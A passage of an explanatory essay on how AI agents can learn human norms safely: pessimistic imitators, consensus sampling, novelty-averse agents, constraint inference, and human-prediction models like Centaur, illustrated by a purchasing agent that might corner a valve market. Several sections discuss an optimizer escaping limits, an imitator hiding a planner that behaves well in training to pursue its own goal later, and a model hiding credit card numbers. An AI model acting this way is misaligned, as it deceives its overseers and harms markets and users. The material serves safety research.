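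Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so she handled roughly 4% of the requests.

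The same method tightens the limit on an optimizer. The pessimistic imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

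This approach has serious drawbacks. A real person's policy presumably takes a very long program to describe, so its prior weight is minuscule and α has to be smaller still. The credible set then includes a vast number of hypotheses, many of which will make different predictions in any new situation. Sometimes no policy will be close enough to the pessimistic imitator, and the agent will have to stop and ask. Staying close to people also limits how far the agent can surpass them. Above all, nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

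*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that does run on existing models. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average over all k. An output to which all the models give the same probability is always accepted, while one to which a single model gives a much higher probability than the others is nearly always rejected. After R rejections, the method returns nothing. With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to a panel of models, except that the method abstains instead of consulting anyone.

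Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. They also tested the method on image generation with three sources, one of which hid credit card numbers in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one attempt and on none with four. This was an easy test, because the source that hid numbers gave all its probability to its own picture. Harmless language models often overlap very little on long answers, and the method would then abstain almost every time. It also offers no protection if the models share a mistake, as they might if they all learned from the same purchasing records.

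Other recent work is about how much help an agent needs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that in general an agent either consults its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this exception to environments where some errors are permanent, provided the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. To apply this result, the company would have to decide whether running 10,000 negotiations is similar to running one.

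Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to an agent that maximizes reward but make it averse to novelty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −L. Take L = 1,000, and suppose the agent's familiar strategies earn about 0.9. A novel scheme with a 99.9% chance of earning 1 and a 0.1% chance of earning −1,000 has an expected reward of about −0.001, so the agent keeps using the familiar strategies. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often.

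In the long run, this agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on almost every step. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that if a short program can recognize an event, the agent's reward-maximizing part never causes that event before a mentor has. Simple unprecedented events, which let the optimizer escape in the 2024 theorem, make this agent cautious. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, it pursues reward by its own methods on nearly all steps. But the ideal version is also impossible to compute, and its safety depends on the mentors. The guarantees still hold if the senior buyer corners the valve market when the agent hands over to her.

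### The dispute over plain imitation

If optimizers are the problem, one option is to run the imitator alone. Cohen and Hutter argue that this would very probably not lead to human extinction, however advanced the imitator. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term for maximum competence, but not to apply the same rules to imitators.

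This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote, because the danger in that theorem comes from the optimizer. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a worry about the imitator itself. An imitator that learns how people plan may get it slightly wrong. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, or stop wanting more of something after a certain point. The essay suggests that the imitator might infer a planner without these limits, which could be dangerous. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and noted that the mistakes may be harmless.

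In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that the data would quickly rule out such a planner, because a superhuman planner would take over the world for almost any goal and the people in the records don't. Krueger called this a very good argument, but he was thinking of neural networks, which may learn through a series of sudden insights. A network might learn to plan before it learns the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it would be dangerous in between. This seems more a reason to finish training before letting an imitator act than to think the finished imitator unsafe.

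The data can't rule out hypotheses, such as the theorem's variants, in which people behave normally until some new event and then plan without limits. Cohen and Hutter consider a similar case, in which the imitator models people as ordinary in most contexts and as perfect optimizers in a few, and they object that this would be a curiously cumbersome model of the data. In the theorem, each variant needs up to Δ extra bits. A large Δ is therefore reassuring for plain sampling, at least if the imitator has a prior like Solomonoff's. How closely a trained network's prior resembles Solomonoff's is an open question.

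Cohen and Hutter also answer arguments about a planner hidden inside the imitator. An imitator may need to reproduce human planning to predict it, but a planning subroutine only returns a plan, and nothing in the argument shows that the imitator would carry the plan out. In a more elaborate argument, adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a subroutine imitates people well during training so that it can pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so further training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

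A simpler objection is that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to. History would look much the same whether people held back or simply lacked the power. There are no data on what a person would do with the power to dominate everyone else, so any claim about what a faithful imitator would do with it is an extrapolation. One critic who makes this objection still thinks imitators are probably safe, but only because they are unlikely to become that powerful. That reason doesn't depend on imitators having human motives, and it gets weaker as AI systems become more capable.

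Defenders reply with evidence from people who have ordinary amounts of power. Money matters less to people the more they have, so someone given $10 million would probably invest it rather than gamble it on a chance at trillions. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator wouldn't grab it all at once. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen adds that an imitator might get human values slightly wrong, but modelling a person as completely indifferent to human life would be an extreme error.

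The reply is fairly convincing about extinction, which almost anyone would reject, though it still rests on a judgement of what people care about. It is much less convincing about the valve market. The purchasing agent gained its power all at once, going from a manager's handful of negotiations to 10,000 on the day the company deployed it. And wanting to corner a market is well within the normal range of human ambition.

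## How a norm is inferred from behaviour

If some managers wanted to corner the valve market but didn't, a norm may have stopped them. The purchasing agent would have to infer that norm from records that never mention it. Researchers treat this as a probability problem and compare how well different possible norms explain what people did.

### From actions back to reasons

The inference has four steps:

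1. List the candidate norms, including the possibility that there is no norm.
2. Give each candidate a prior probability.
3. Work out how likely people following each candidate would be to act as the records show.
4. Multiply each candidate's prior by that likelihood and rescale, as the Bayesian imitator does with its weights.

In symbols, P(n | D) ∝ P(n) × P(D | n), where n is a candidate norm, D is the records, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

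The norm learner's hypotheses are rules or goals, from which it works out the behaviour by planning, whereas the imitator's hypotheses are complete policies. A rule such as "never buy up a whole market" applies to s* as directly as to any situation in the records.

Step 3 needs a model of how people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, usually assumes that people are noisily rational:

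P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over every action open to them. β measures how reliably they pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best one. If a manager is choosing between two suppliers' offers and one is worth one unit more than the other, a manager with β = 1 accepts the better offer 73% of the time, and a manager with β = 3 accepts it 95% of the time.

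The formula can also be used to infer values from choices. Suppose a manager chooses a fast supplier over a cheap one on 80 of 100 orders. The odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.4. She evidently cares more about the time than the saving. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard method for inferring the weight of many considerations at once, which applies the exponential formula to whole courses of action. The learner gives each feature, such as price or speed, a weight in the reward. It then adjusts the weights until the features of the behaviour it predicts match, on average, those of the recorded behaviour.

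*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) uses this kind of inference to explain how children learn whose interests count. In its model, a moral theory is a set of weights on principles for valuing other people, such as giving special consideration to relatives. A child who infers these weights can judge cases involving strangers, which they couldn't do by copying adults case by case. The model also pools evidence from different people and contexts, so a few observations of each can be enough.

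Noisy rationality is a crude account of human error because it assumes that people plan perfectly and then slip. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, describe someone in a maze who wants a red gem behind two locked doors, uses their only key on the first door, and gets stuck at the second. Human observers still think the person wants the red gem. The formula shifts probability to a yellow gem that is still within reach, since a perfect planner who wanted the red one would have fetched more keys first. Applying it to the managers would lead to a similar mistake if cornering the market had never occurred to them.

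### Norms as missing actions

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people were pursuing, and a variant called inverse constrained reinforcement learning to infer what they were avoiding. In the variant, they assume that the task reward is known and look for the norm that explains why people avoid some profitable actions. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they make this assumption because different mixes of reward and constraint can produce the same behaviour. For example, a manager who buys 400 valves may want only 400, or may want thousands and hold back to follow a norm.

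*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if we represent the norm as a penalty in the reward instead of a constraint, the learned penalty may not prevent the behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the agent learns that cornering a market is as bad as losing $1 million. That penalty would deter a manager who stood to gain $100,000 but not an agent that stood to gain $50 million, whereas a constraint would stop both.

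Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the method that much of this research builds on. If C is a set of forbidden things, the probability of a course of action ξ that C permits is

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C)

and the probability of one that C forbids is zero. R(ξ) is the task reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over everything C permits. Forbidding something removes it from the sum, which makes everything still permitted more likely. If unconstrained people would have done the forbidden things with probability p, each permitted course of action becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. Scobee and Sastry treat all the constraint sets they consider as equally plausible at the start. The best one therefore forbids as much as possible of what unconstrained people would have done, without forbidding anything that anyone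 did.

Choosing constraints only to make the records as probable as possible would forbid everything absent from them and produce a very cautious imitator. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, such as a ban on one place or one action, and stopping when the next would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the underlying trade-off between the probability of the records and the size of the constraint set.

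Scobee and Sastry first tested their method on 100 simulated journeys across a nine-by-nine grid. It found several of the real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The travellers were heading for the bottom-right corner, so they would rarely have moved that way even if allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method had already learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. It correctly inferred that something was in the middle, but it missed some of the blocked squares and wrongly marked three others as blocked.

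Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything that people can't or mustn't do, so the term covers obstacles as well as norms. A road's speed limit and the limits of a car's engine both count. The difference may not matter for a robot that will drive the same car. But the purchasing agent has a far larger capacity than the managers, so it has to distinguish the norms they followed from the limits on what they could do.

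### The purchasing records

Suppose the records contain a thousand small purchases, and no buyer could afford more than 6% of a market. The buyers may follow a norm against buying up markets, or they may simply have lacked the money. They would have made small purchases either way, so each record is equally likely under both explanations. If the odds between the explanations were even at the start, they are still even after a thousand records, and more records of the same kind would not change them.

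Now add 40 buyers who could each have bought half of a market and did not. Cases like these, in which people could act but refrained, are the informative ones. Suppose a buyer would never buy half of a market if there were a norm against it, but would do so 10% of the time otherwise. The probability that all 40 refrain is then 1 if the norm exists and 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, if it does not. Starting from even odds, the probability that the norm exists rises to 1/(1 + 0.015), or about 98.5%. This is Scobee and Sastry's formula with p = 0.1 and 40 records.

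The answer depends heavily on the numbers that go in:

| Prior probability of the norm | How often a buyer without the norm would buy half the market | Probability of the norm after 40 buyers refrain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 1% | 60% |

The 10% figure is the hardest of these to justify. In the noisily rational model, with an ordinary purchase as the only alternative, it implies that a buyer without the norm usually considers the scheme a bad deal, perhaps because of the risk. If such buyers considered it a good deal, they would go ahead more than half the time, and the chance that all 40 would refrain would be less than one in a trillion. Measuring the rate directly would require finding buyers who had the money and were known to lack the norm.

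The calculation also assumes that the 40 buyers decided independently. If they all worked for the same cautious boss, their decisions are closer to one observation than to 40. If they all held back because they feared regulators, observing more buyers like them wouldn't reveal that.

Records of rich and restrained buyers may be scarce. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) offers a way to generate similar evidence. The method learns from an expert's demonstrations how the world responds to actions, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts which would have earned more. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that if the expert's behaviour was the best that the constraints allow, any alternative that earns more must break a constraint. The method can therefore treat these alternatives as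 examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone having to try them.

For the purchasing agent, this would mean noticing that a manager could have made more money by ordering 450 valves and reselling 50. The proof assumes an expert who never overlooks an opportunity, and few purchasing managers probably meet that standard. The method also covers only actions close to the demonstrations, where its predictions are most reliable, so it would not consider buying the whole market when the manager ordered 400 valves.

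### Broken norms and situations that never come up

Scobee and Sastry's method discards any constraint that even one record violates. The managers violate the three-quote norm on eight of every 100 large orders, so the method could not learn it.

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) describes a learner that would make a similar mistake. It first watches other agents do a task and sorts the possible actions in each state. An action counts as obligatory if everyone takes it, permitted if only some do, and forbidden if nobody does. The learner then practises the task using only the obligatory and permitted actions. After seeing one manager skip the quotes, it would conclude that skipping them is permitted.

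Scheutz and Little tested this kind of inference in a simulated supermarket, where the teachers were software agents that had learned to shop without breaking rules such as "don't bump into people". On the task of fetching a basket, the learner found exactly one obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where it had to act. It reached the basket nearly every time from the start of practice, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. Most of the 278 obligatory actions were presumably steps on the quickest route to the baskets.

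A more robust approach is to assume that people who follow a norm occasionally break it. Suppose that buyers with the norm against buying up markets still do so 1% of the time, and that one of the 40 did. Starting from even odds, the probability that the buyers have the norm is then about 80%. If the learner assumed perfect compliance, it would be zero.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan take this approach. In their simulation, agents gather apples beside a river that they have to keep clean, and a newcomer tries to work out their norms. It starts with 68 candidates, gives each a prior probability of 5%, and adopts those that reach 95%. It uses the noisily rational formula and assumes that breaking a norm has a cost, so violations are unlikely but possible. (With the same prior and threshold, the purchasing agent would need 56 restrained buyers instead of 40.)

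The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error can take millions. When the other agents followed five norms, it found 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. One of the false ones was "don't move when more than 55% of the river is dirty". The others never moved in those conditions because they always cleaned the river before it got that dirty. This is the same mistake as inferring a norm from the purchases of buyers who couldn't afford more than 6% of the market.

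The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a real norm, which required farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river. A farmer had to chase a cleaner around the map to pay them, and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that there was no such norm, and its confidence in the norm averaged only 40% at the end.

Corrections are easier to interpret than behaviour. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a robot, Baxter, that learns from remarks such as "No Baxter, that's mine!" The person says this while Baxter is picking something up to throw it away, so Baxter can clearly perform the action and the person is clearly objecting to it. After each prohibition, the robot looks for a general rule that covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. After each permission, it narrows any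 rule that wrongly covered the object.

The robot can also use its rules to infer ownership. If it already knows not to throw away other people's property, and someone stops it from throwing away a block, it infers that the block probably belongs to somebody. When more than 10% of what people have told it conflicts with its rules, it revises the rules. Otherwise it keeps them and updates its beliefs about who owns what. This requires somebody to be there to object, and in the valve market they might object only after the agent had bought everything.

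### New layouts and new tasks

A cloned policy provides little guidance when the furniture is moved. How widely an inferred norm applies depends on what it refers to. A ban on one square of floor still applies to someone crossing the room towards a different goal, but it is useless in another room. Scheutz and Little say that their simple obligations don't transfer easily to a supermarket with a different layout. If the learner reaches a position that none of its teachers visited, it hasn't learned how to leave.

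Scheutz and Little therefore added a procedure that compares whole shopping trips, finds the places that all of them pass through, and notes what changed there. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred that a shopper must at some point have a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave. These rules would make sense in any supermarket, though Scheutz and Little didn't try them in a second one. They also left a comparison with behavioural cloning to later work. Their learner does have a clear advantage over a clone, because it can combine the best parts of different teachers' trips and do better than any of them.

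Tan and colleagues' rules refer to ownership, so they apply to objects the robot has never handled. After a single reprimand about one red block, the real robot left the speaker's other blocks alone. In simulation, there were 20 blocks, and three people owned 15 of them between them. When the robot was unsure who owned what and had been told the rules for only a quarter of the blocks, it correctly judged what it was allowed to do 76% of the time. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been right 58% of the time. When asked to throw away everything except what a norm protected, the robot made about six mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that learned nothing. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's norms are also about kinds of things, such as apples on someone else's land, so they should work on another map, but the experiments used only one environment.

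Zhang and colleagues compared inferred constraints with an imitation method called IQ-Learn, though not on new layouts. In a zigzag maze, a planner using the inferred constraints reached the goal from about 19 of 20 starting points, while the imitator reached it from seven. Both spent about 9% of their time in forbidden areas. In another maze, the planner reached the goal from about 18 starting points and the imitator from five, but the planner broke the constraint 8.5% of the time and the imitator almost never did. Inferred constraints had a clearer advantage with a simulated four-legged robot. The imitator broke the constraint on 14.5% of steps and barely did its task, while the robot using inferred constraints broke it on 1.5% and earned more than nine times the reward.

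The best evidence on new layouts comes from the simulated cafés and shops of Li and colleagues. A language model writes a plain-language description of the norm it infers, then uses that description in a layout it hasn't seen. Claude Opus 5's success rate was only four percentage points lower in new layouts than in the familiar one. For norms about which places people may enter, it was 69.4% in both. Li and colleagues also trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, for a million steps on each norm. Like a clone, these networks learned only a policy, but they learned it from rewards rather than demonstrations. On the same norms about places, the success rate of the better type of network fell from 44.4% in the familiar layout to 8.3% in new ones.

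### Who writes the list of norms

Most of these systems choose among norms that a person has already described in some form. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated their 68 candidates from a fixed set of conditions, such as how dirty the river is and which way an agent is facing. Tan and colleagues' robot can build its own rules, but only from concepts it starts with, such as an object's owner, colour and location. Scheutz and Little's learner needs someone to tell it that "has a basket" and "has paid" are facts to track.

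If the right norm isn't on the list, the update will favour whichever wrong one best explains the behaviour. Suppose the purchasing agent's only candidates are "no norm" and "never order more than 1,000 of anything". The 40 restrained buyers would then count as evidence for the second, as long as none of them placed a larger order. The agent might refuse to order 1,200 screws but be willing to buy all 900 units of a rare component. Zhang and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that learns which states are forbidden, but somebody still has to choose the network's inputs. If the inputs include the size of each order but not the agent's share of the market, the network can't represent the norm.

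Language models are a natural way around this, since they can propose a norm in ordinary words. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggested in 2024 that they could supply the prior. But the models that Li and colleagues tested were poor at updating on evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of episodes when it was told the norm, and in 44% when it had to infer it. In one episode it inferred that nobody may come within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters did so 173 times without any penalty. The model dropped this rule only after it received a penalty itself, long after almost any Bayesian learner would have done so.

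Language models can also mistake a habit for a norm. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a group of AI agents that discuss exam questions and reply only to participants who follow a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. The group also had pointless habits that it didn't enforce, such as using the made-up word "velmish". A separate language model, assigned to work out the rule for the newcomer, often copied the habits along with the rule, and in one case described all of them as compulsory. The copying continued even when Wynn and colleagues penalized it.

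Li and colleagues got a better result when they added an irrelevant habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight. But their task gives clearer feedback, because a red X marks the exact move that broke the norm, while Wynn and colleagues' newcomer just gets no answer.

Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues trained a small model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other characters' actions. Its success rate on norms it hadn't seen rose from zero to 13.7%, but it learned almost nothing from how the others behaved. The larger models also learned hardly anything from watching others comply, and in the purchasing example the only evidence for the norm is that 40 people complied.

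## Whether modelling people's reasons predicts them better in new situations

Inferring norms is harder than copying actions. In new situations, it helps only if a model of what causes people's behaviour predicts them better than a model fitted directly to the behaviour. Psychologists and economists have tested whether it does, mostly with gambles, simple games and laboratory tasks.

### Infants and the lamp

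In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed infants an adult switching on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. When the infants got a turn a week later, 69% used their heads if the adult's hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands.

Their explanation is that the infants worked out why she had used her head. If her hands were free, she must have had some reason not to use them. If her hands were full, she had to use her head, but the infants could use their hands. The purchasing agent has to make the same kind of inference to tell whether the managers were unwilling or unable to buy up a market.

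Later experiments reproduced the result but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when infants could first get used to seeing the adult with her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied her. She still had no choice but to use her head, so infants in the original experiment may have copied less because the blanket distracted them.

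Another explanation is that infants copy movements their own bodies can make, and they need their hands on the table to lean forward. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, which itself found no evidence of rational inference, describes a test of this idea by Paulus and colleagues. In one condition, the adult rested her hands on two balls on the table. Infants copied her most often when her hands were on the table, with or without the balls. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied that those results have other explanations too.

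With about 14 infants in each group, these experiments are too small to be conclusive. Even if Gergely and colleagues are right, they showed how infants learn, not that learning this way leads to better predictions. Testing that requires scoring the predictions of a model of people's reasons against those of a model of their actions alone.

### Gambles

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of predicting what sum people would accept instead of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $10. It uses answers gathered from 44 groups of people.

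The first way used economic models, which assume that people weigh prizes and probabilities according to a fixed formula. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number, for how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and allows for people giving some probabilities too much or too little weight. The second way used "black boxes", which look for any pattern that connects the gambles to the answers. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

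When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods on the same group, the black boxes did slightly better, beating both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. Even so, prospect theory's error was on average only 6% larger than the random forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the second group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. Prospect theory and the random forest both got close to 1 in their best cases, but in the worst 5% of cases, prospect theory's ratio was at least 2.62 and the random forest's was at least 6.42.

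A simplified example from the paper shows why. Suppose the only data are that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility theory and a decision tree can both fit this perfectly. Now suppose they are offered a gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. The theory predicts that people will value it at a little under $11. The only value in the tree's training data is $3, so it predicts $3, even though this gamble can't pay less than $10.

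The economic models had an advantage when the gambles were new, but not when only the people were new. Thirty of the groups came from one study that offered almost exactly the same 27 gambles in 30 countries. The methods' transfer errors were indistinguishable among these groups. The random forest did worst when its training data came from one of three groups whose gambles all had the same two prizes. Its error was then about 5.5 times prospect theory's on average, compared with 1.4 times in the other cases. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

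This is good evidence that modelling how people weigh their options helps predict their choices in situations the data doesn't cover. But the black-box models started with no knowledge of people, unlike a language model.

### Games that nobody had played

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used the language model GPT-4o to predict how people play a simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. In an earlier experiment, students mostly asked for 17 or 18. GPT-4o, with no special instructions, asked for 19 in 87% of its attempts.

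Manning and Horton created GPT-4o agents with ten different instructions, most of which specified how many steps ahead to think. They then found the mixture of these agents that best matched the students' choices. For comparison, they made a mixture of ten agents that were each told to always pick a particular number from 11 to 20. This mixture, in effect a behavioural clone, matched the students' choices perfectly. They also fitted a mixture of agents playing historical figures, and the best fit was 89% Julius Caesar.

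When the payoffs changed, the students' choices changed too. The agents that thought ahead predicted the new choices better than uninstructed GPT-4o, reducing the KL divergence by 84% in one variant and 71% in another. The number-pickers did worse than uninstructed GPT-4o on both because they kept choosing the same numbers. Manning and Horton also ran four new games with 955 people, who chose from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. The agents that thought ahead reduced the divergence by at least 53% in every game. The number-pickers were still instructed to pick numbers from 11 to 20, which the new games didn't allow.

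For their largest test, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320 with different ranges, bonuses and rules. In some games the players had to cooperate to get the bonus, while in others only one could win it. The 4,249 participants covered nearly all of the 1,500 games, with about three people per game. On average, the theory-based agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as uninstructed GPT-4o did. They also beat two standard theories, with a ratio of 1.38 against Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the other's, and 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model, a formula for how people reason about each other's reasoning.

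But the agents gave people's choices only 1.22 times as much probability as a uniform guess over the available numbers. Since 1.22 is lower than the other ratios, all three rivals did worse than guessing. The scoring method punishes confident mistakes, which partly explains this, although Manning and Horton softened the predictions of GPT-4o and Nash equilibrium by mixing in 20% random choice. (The cognitive hierarchy model already includes about that much.)

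The cognitive hierarchy model represents people's reasoning but still predicted poorly, which is a problem for the simple claim that modelling reasons improves prediction. Manning and Horton had to set its one parameter from earlier studies of other games, and a better value might have helped. Its formula also assumes that the least sophisticated players choose at random, whatever the rules. GPT-4o could read the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out what "thinking two steps ahead" might mean there. The theory helped most when a language model with a lot of background knowledge applied it.

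### A clone that generalizes

Centaur is a large-scale example of behavioural cloning. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They trained it to predict each choice from the text before it, including the person's earlier choices. They did not give it explanations of why people chose as they did.

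Binz and colleagues compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which psychologists design to describe how people learn or decide in a particular kind of task. The table converts the models' scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option a person chose.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
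| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

The new cover story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. In the third test, people repeatedly chose among three options to find the one that paid best. The training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model predicted people's choices little better than guessing, which would be right 33% of the time.

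Here the system fitted to behaviour transferred better than the structured models, the opposite of what Andrews and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Centaur, as well as being fitted to behaviour, began as a language model, Llama, trained on a huge amount of human writing, much of it about why people do things. On the task with three options, Llama was already far ahead of the cognitive model before any training on the experiments. On the magic carpet task, though, Llama was slightly behind, and Centaur moved ahead only because of the extra training.

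Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur relies on superficial patterns. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best, so the transcripts no longer explained what people were trying to do. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four. When they left only the choices, it still did better on two. When they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J, Centaur mostly kept predicting people's actual choices and again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.

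The first two results show that Centaur can predict people fairly well without knowing their goal, perhaps because people tend to repeat or alternate their choices. The third is weaker evidence. The transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, so anyone trying to predict them should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so it made some use of them. All four tasks were familiar, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that Liu and Ding didn't address Centaur's success in situations it hadn't encountered.

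A more worrying criticism concerns Centaur's behaviour when it acts on its own. Predicting a person's next choice from their real previous choices is easier than producing a whole run of choices, because errors can build up over a run, as they do when a cloned driver drifts off the road. Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole runs in three kinds of experiment and found that it behaved much like people. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that its generated behaviour differed systematically from people's. A good model of human memory would include its limits, but O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, describes critics who complain that Centaur can recall far too many digits and has superhuman reaction times.

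Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition that could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead, even though its simulated choices in one task show the same mix of planners and non-planners as people's. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they matter less for prediction. If anything, the second suggests that a system can reproduce the effects of planning without anyone having built a planner into it.

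Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, combined the two approaches by using Centaur to find theories. AI agents designed experiments about choosing between two products, Centaur replaced the human participants, and the agents rewrote whichever of two competing theories explained its choices less well. After 25 rounds, Jagadish and colleagues tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory's predictions of the share of people choosing a given product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 points for the two textbook theories the agents had started from.

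Those starting theories were easy to beat because they ignore how much better one product is than another on any given feature, and the task was full of such differences. Jagadish and colleagues also didn't compare the new theories with Centaur's predictions, so we don't know from this experiment whether a theory derived from Centaur's choices predicts people better than Centaur does. They expect Centaur to become less reliable as experiments move further from its training data, and recommend switching to human participants when that happens.

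Overall, the tests favour models of people's reasons over models that only fit their behaviour, such as a random forest or a set of agents that always pick the same number. They don't show that modelling reasons predicts better than a clone with a language model's background knowledge. The situations were also only modestly new: different gambles, different rules for picking a number, or an added third option.

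### Predicting people and guiding an agent

If a model of the managers' reasons predicted their behaviour better than any clone did, the company would know more about what its managers would do in a new case. It would still need a further argument to conclude that the purchasing agent should do the same.

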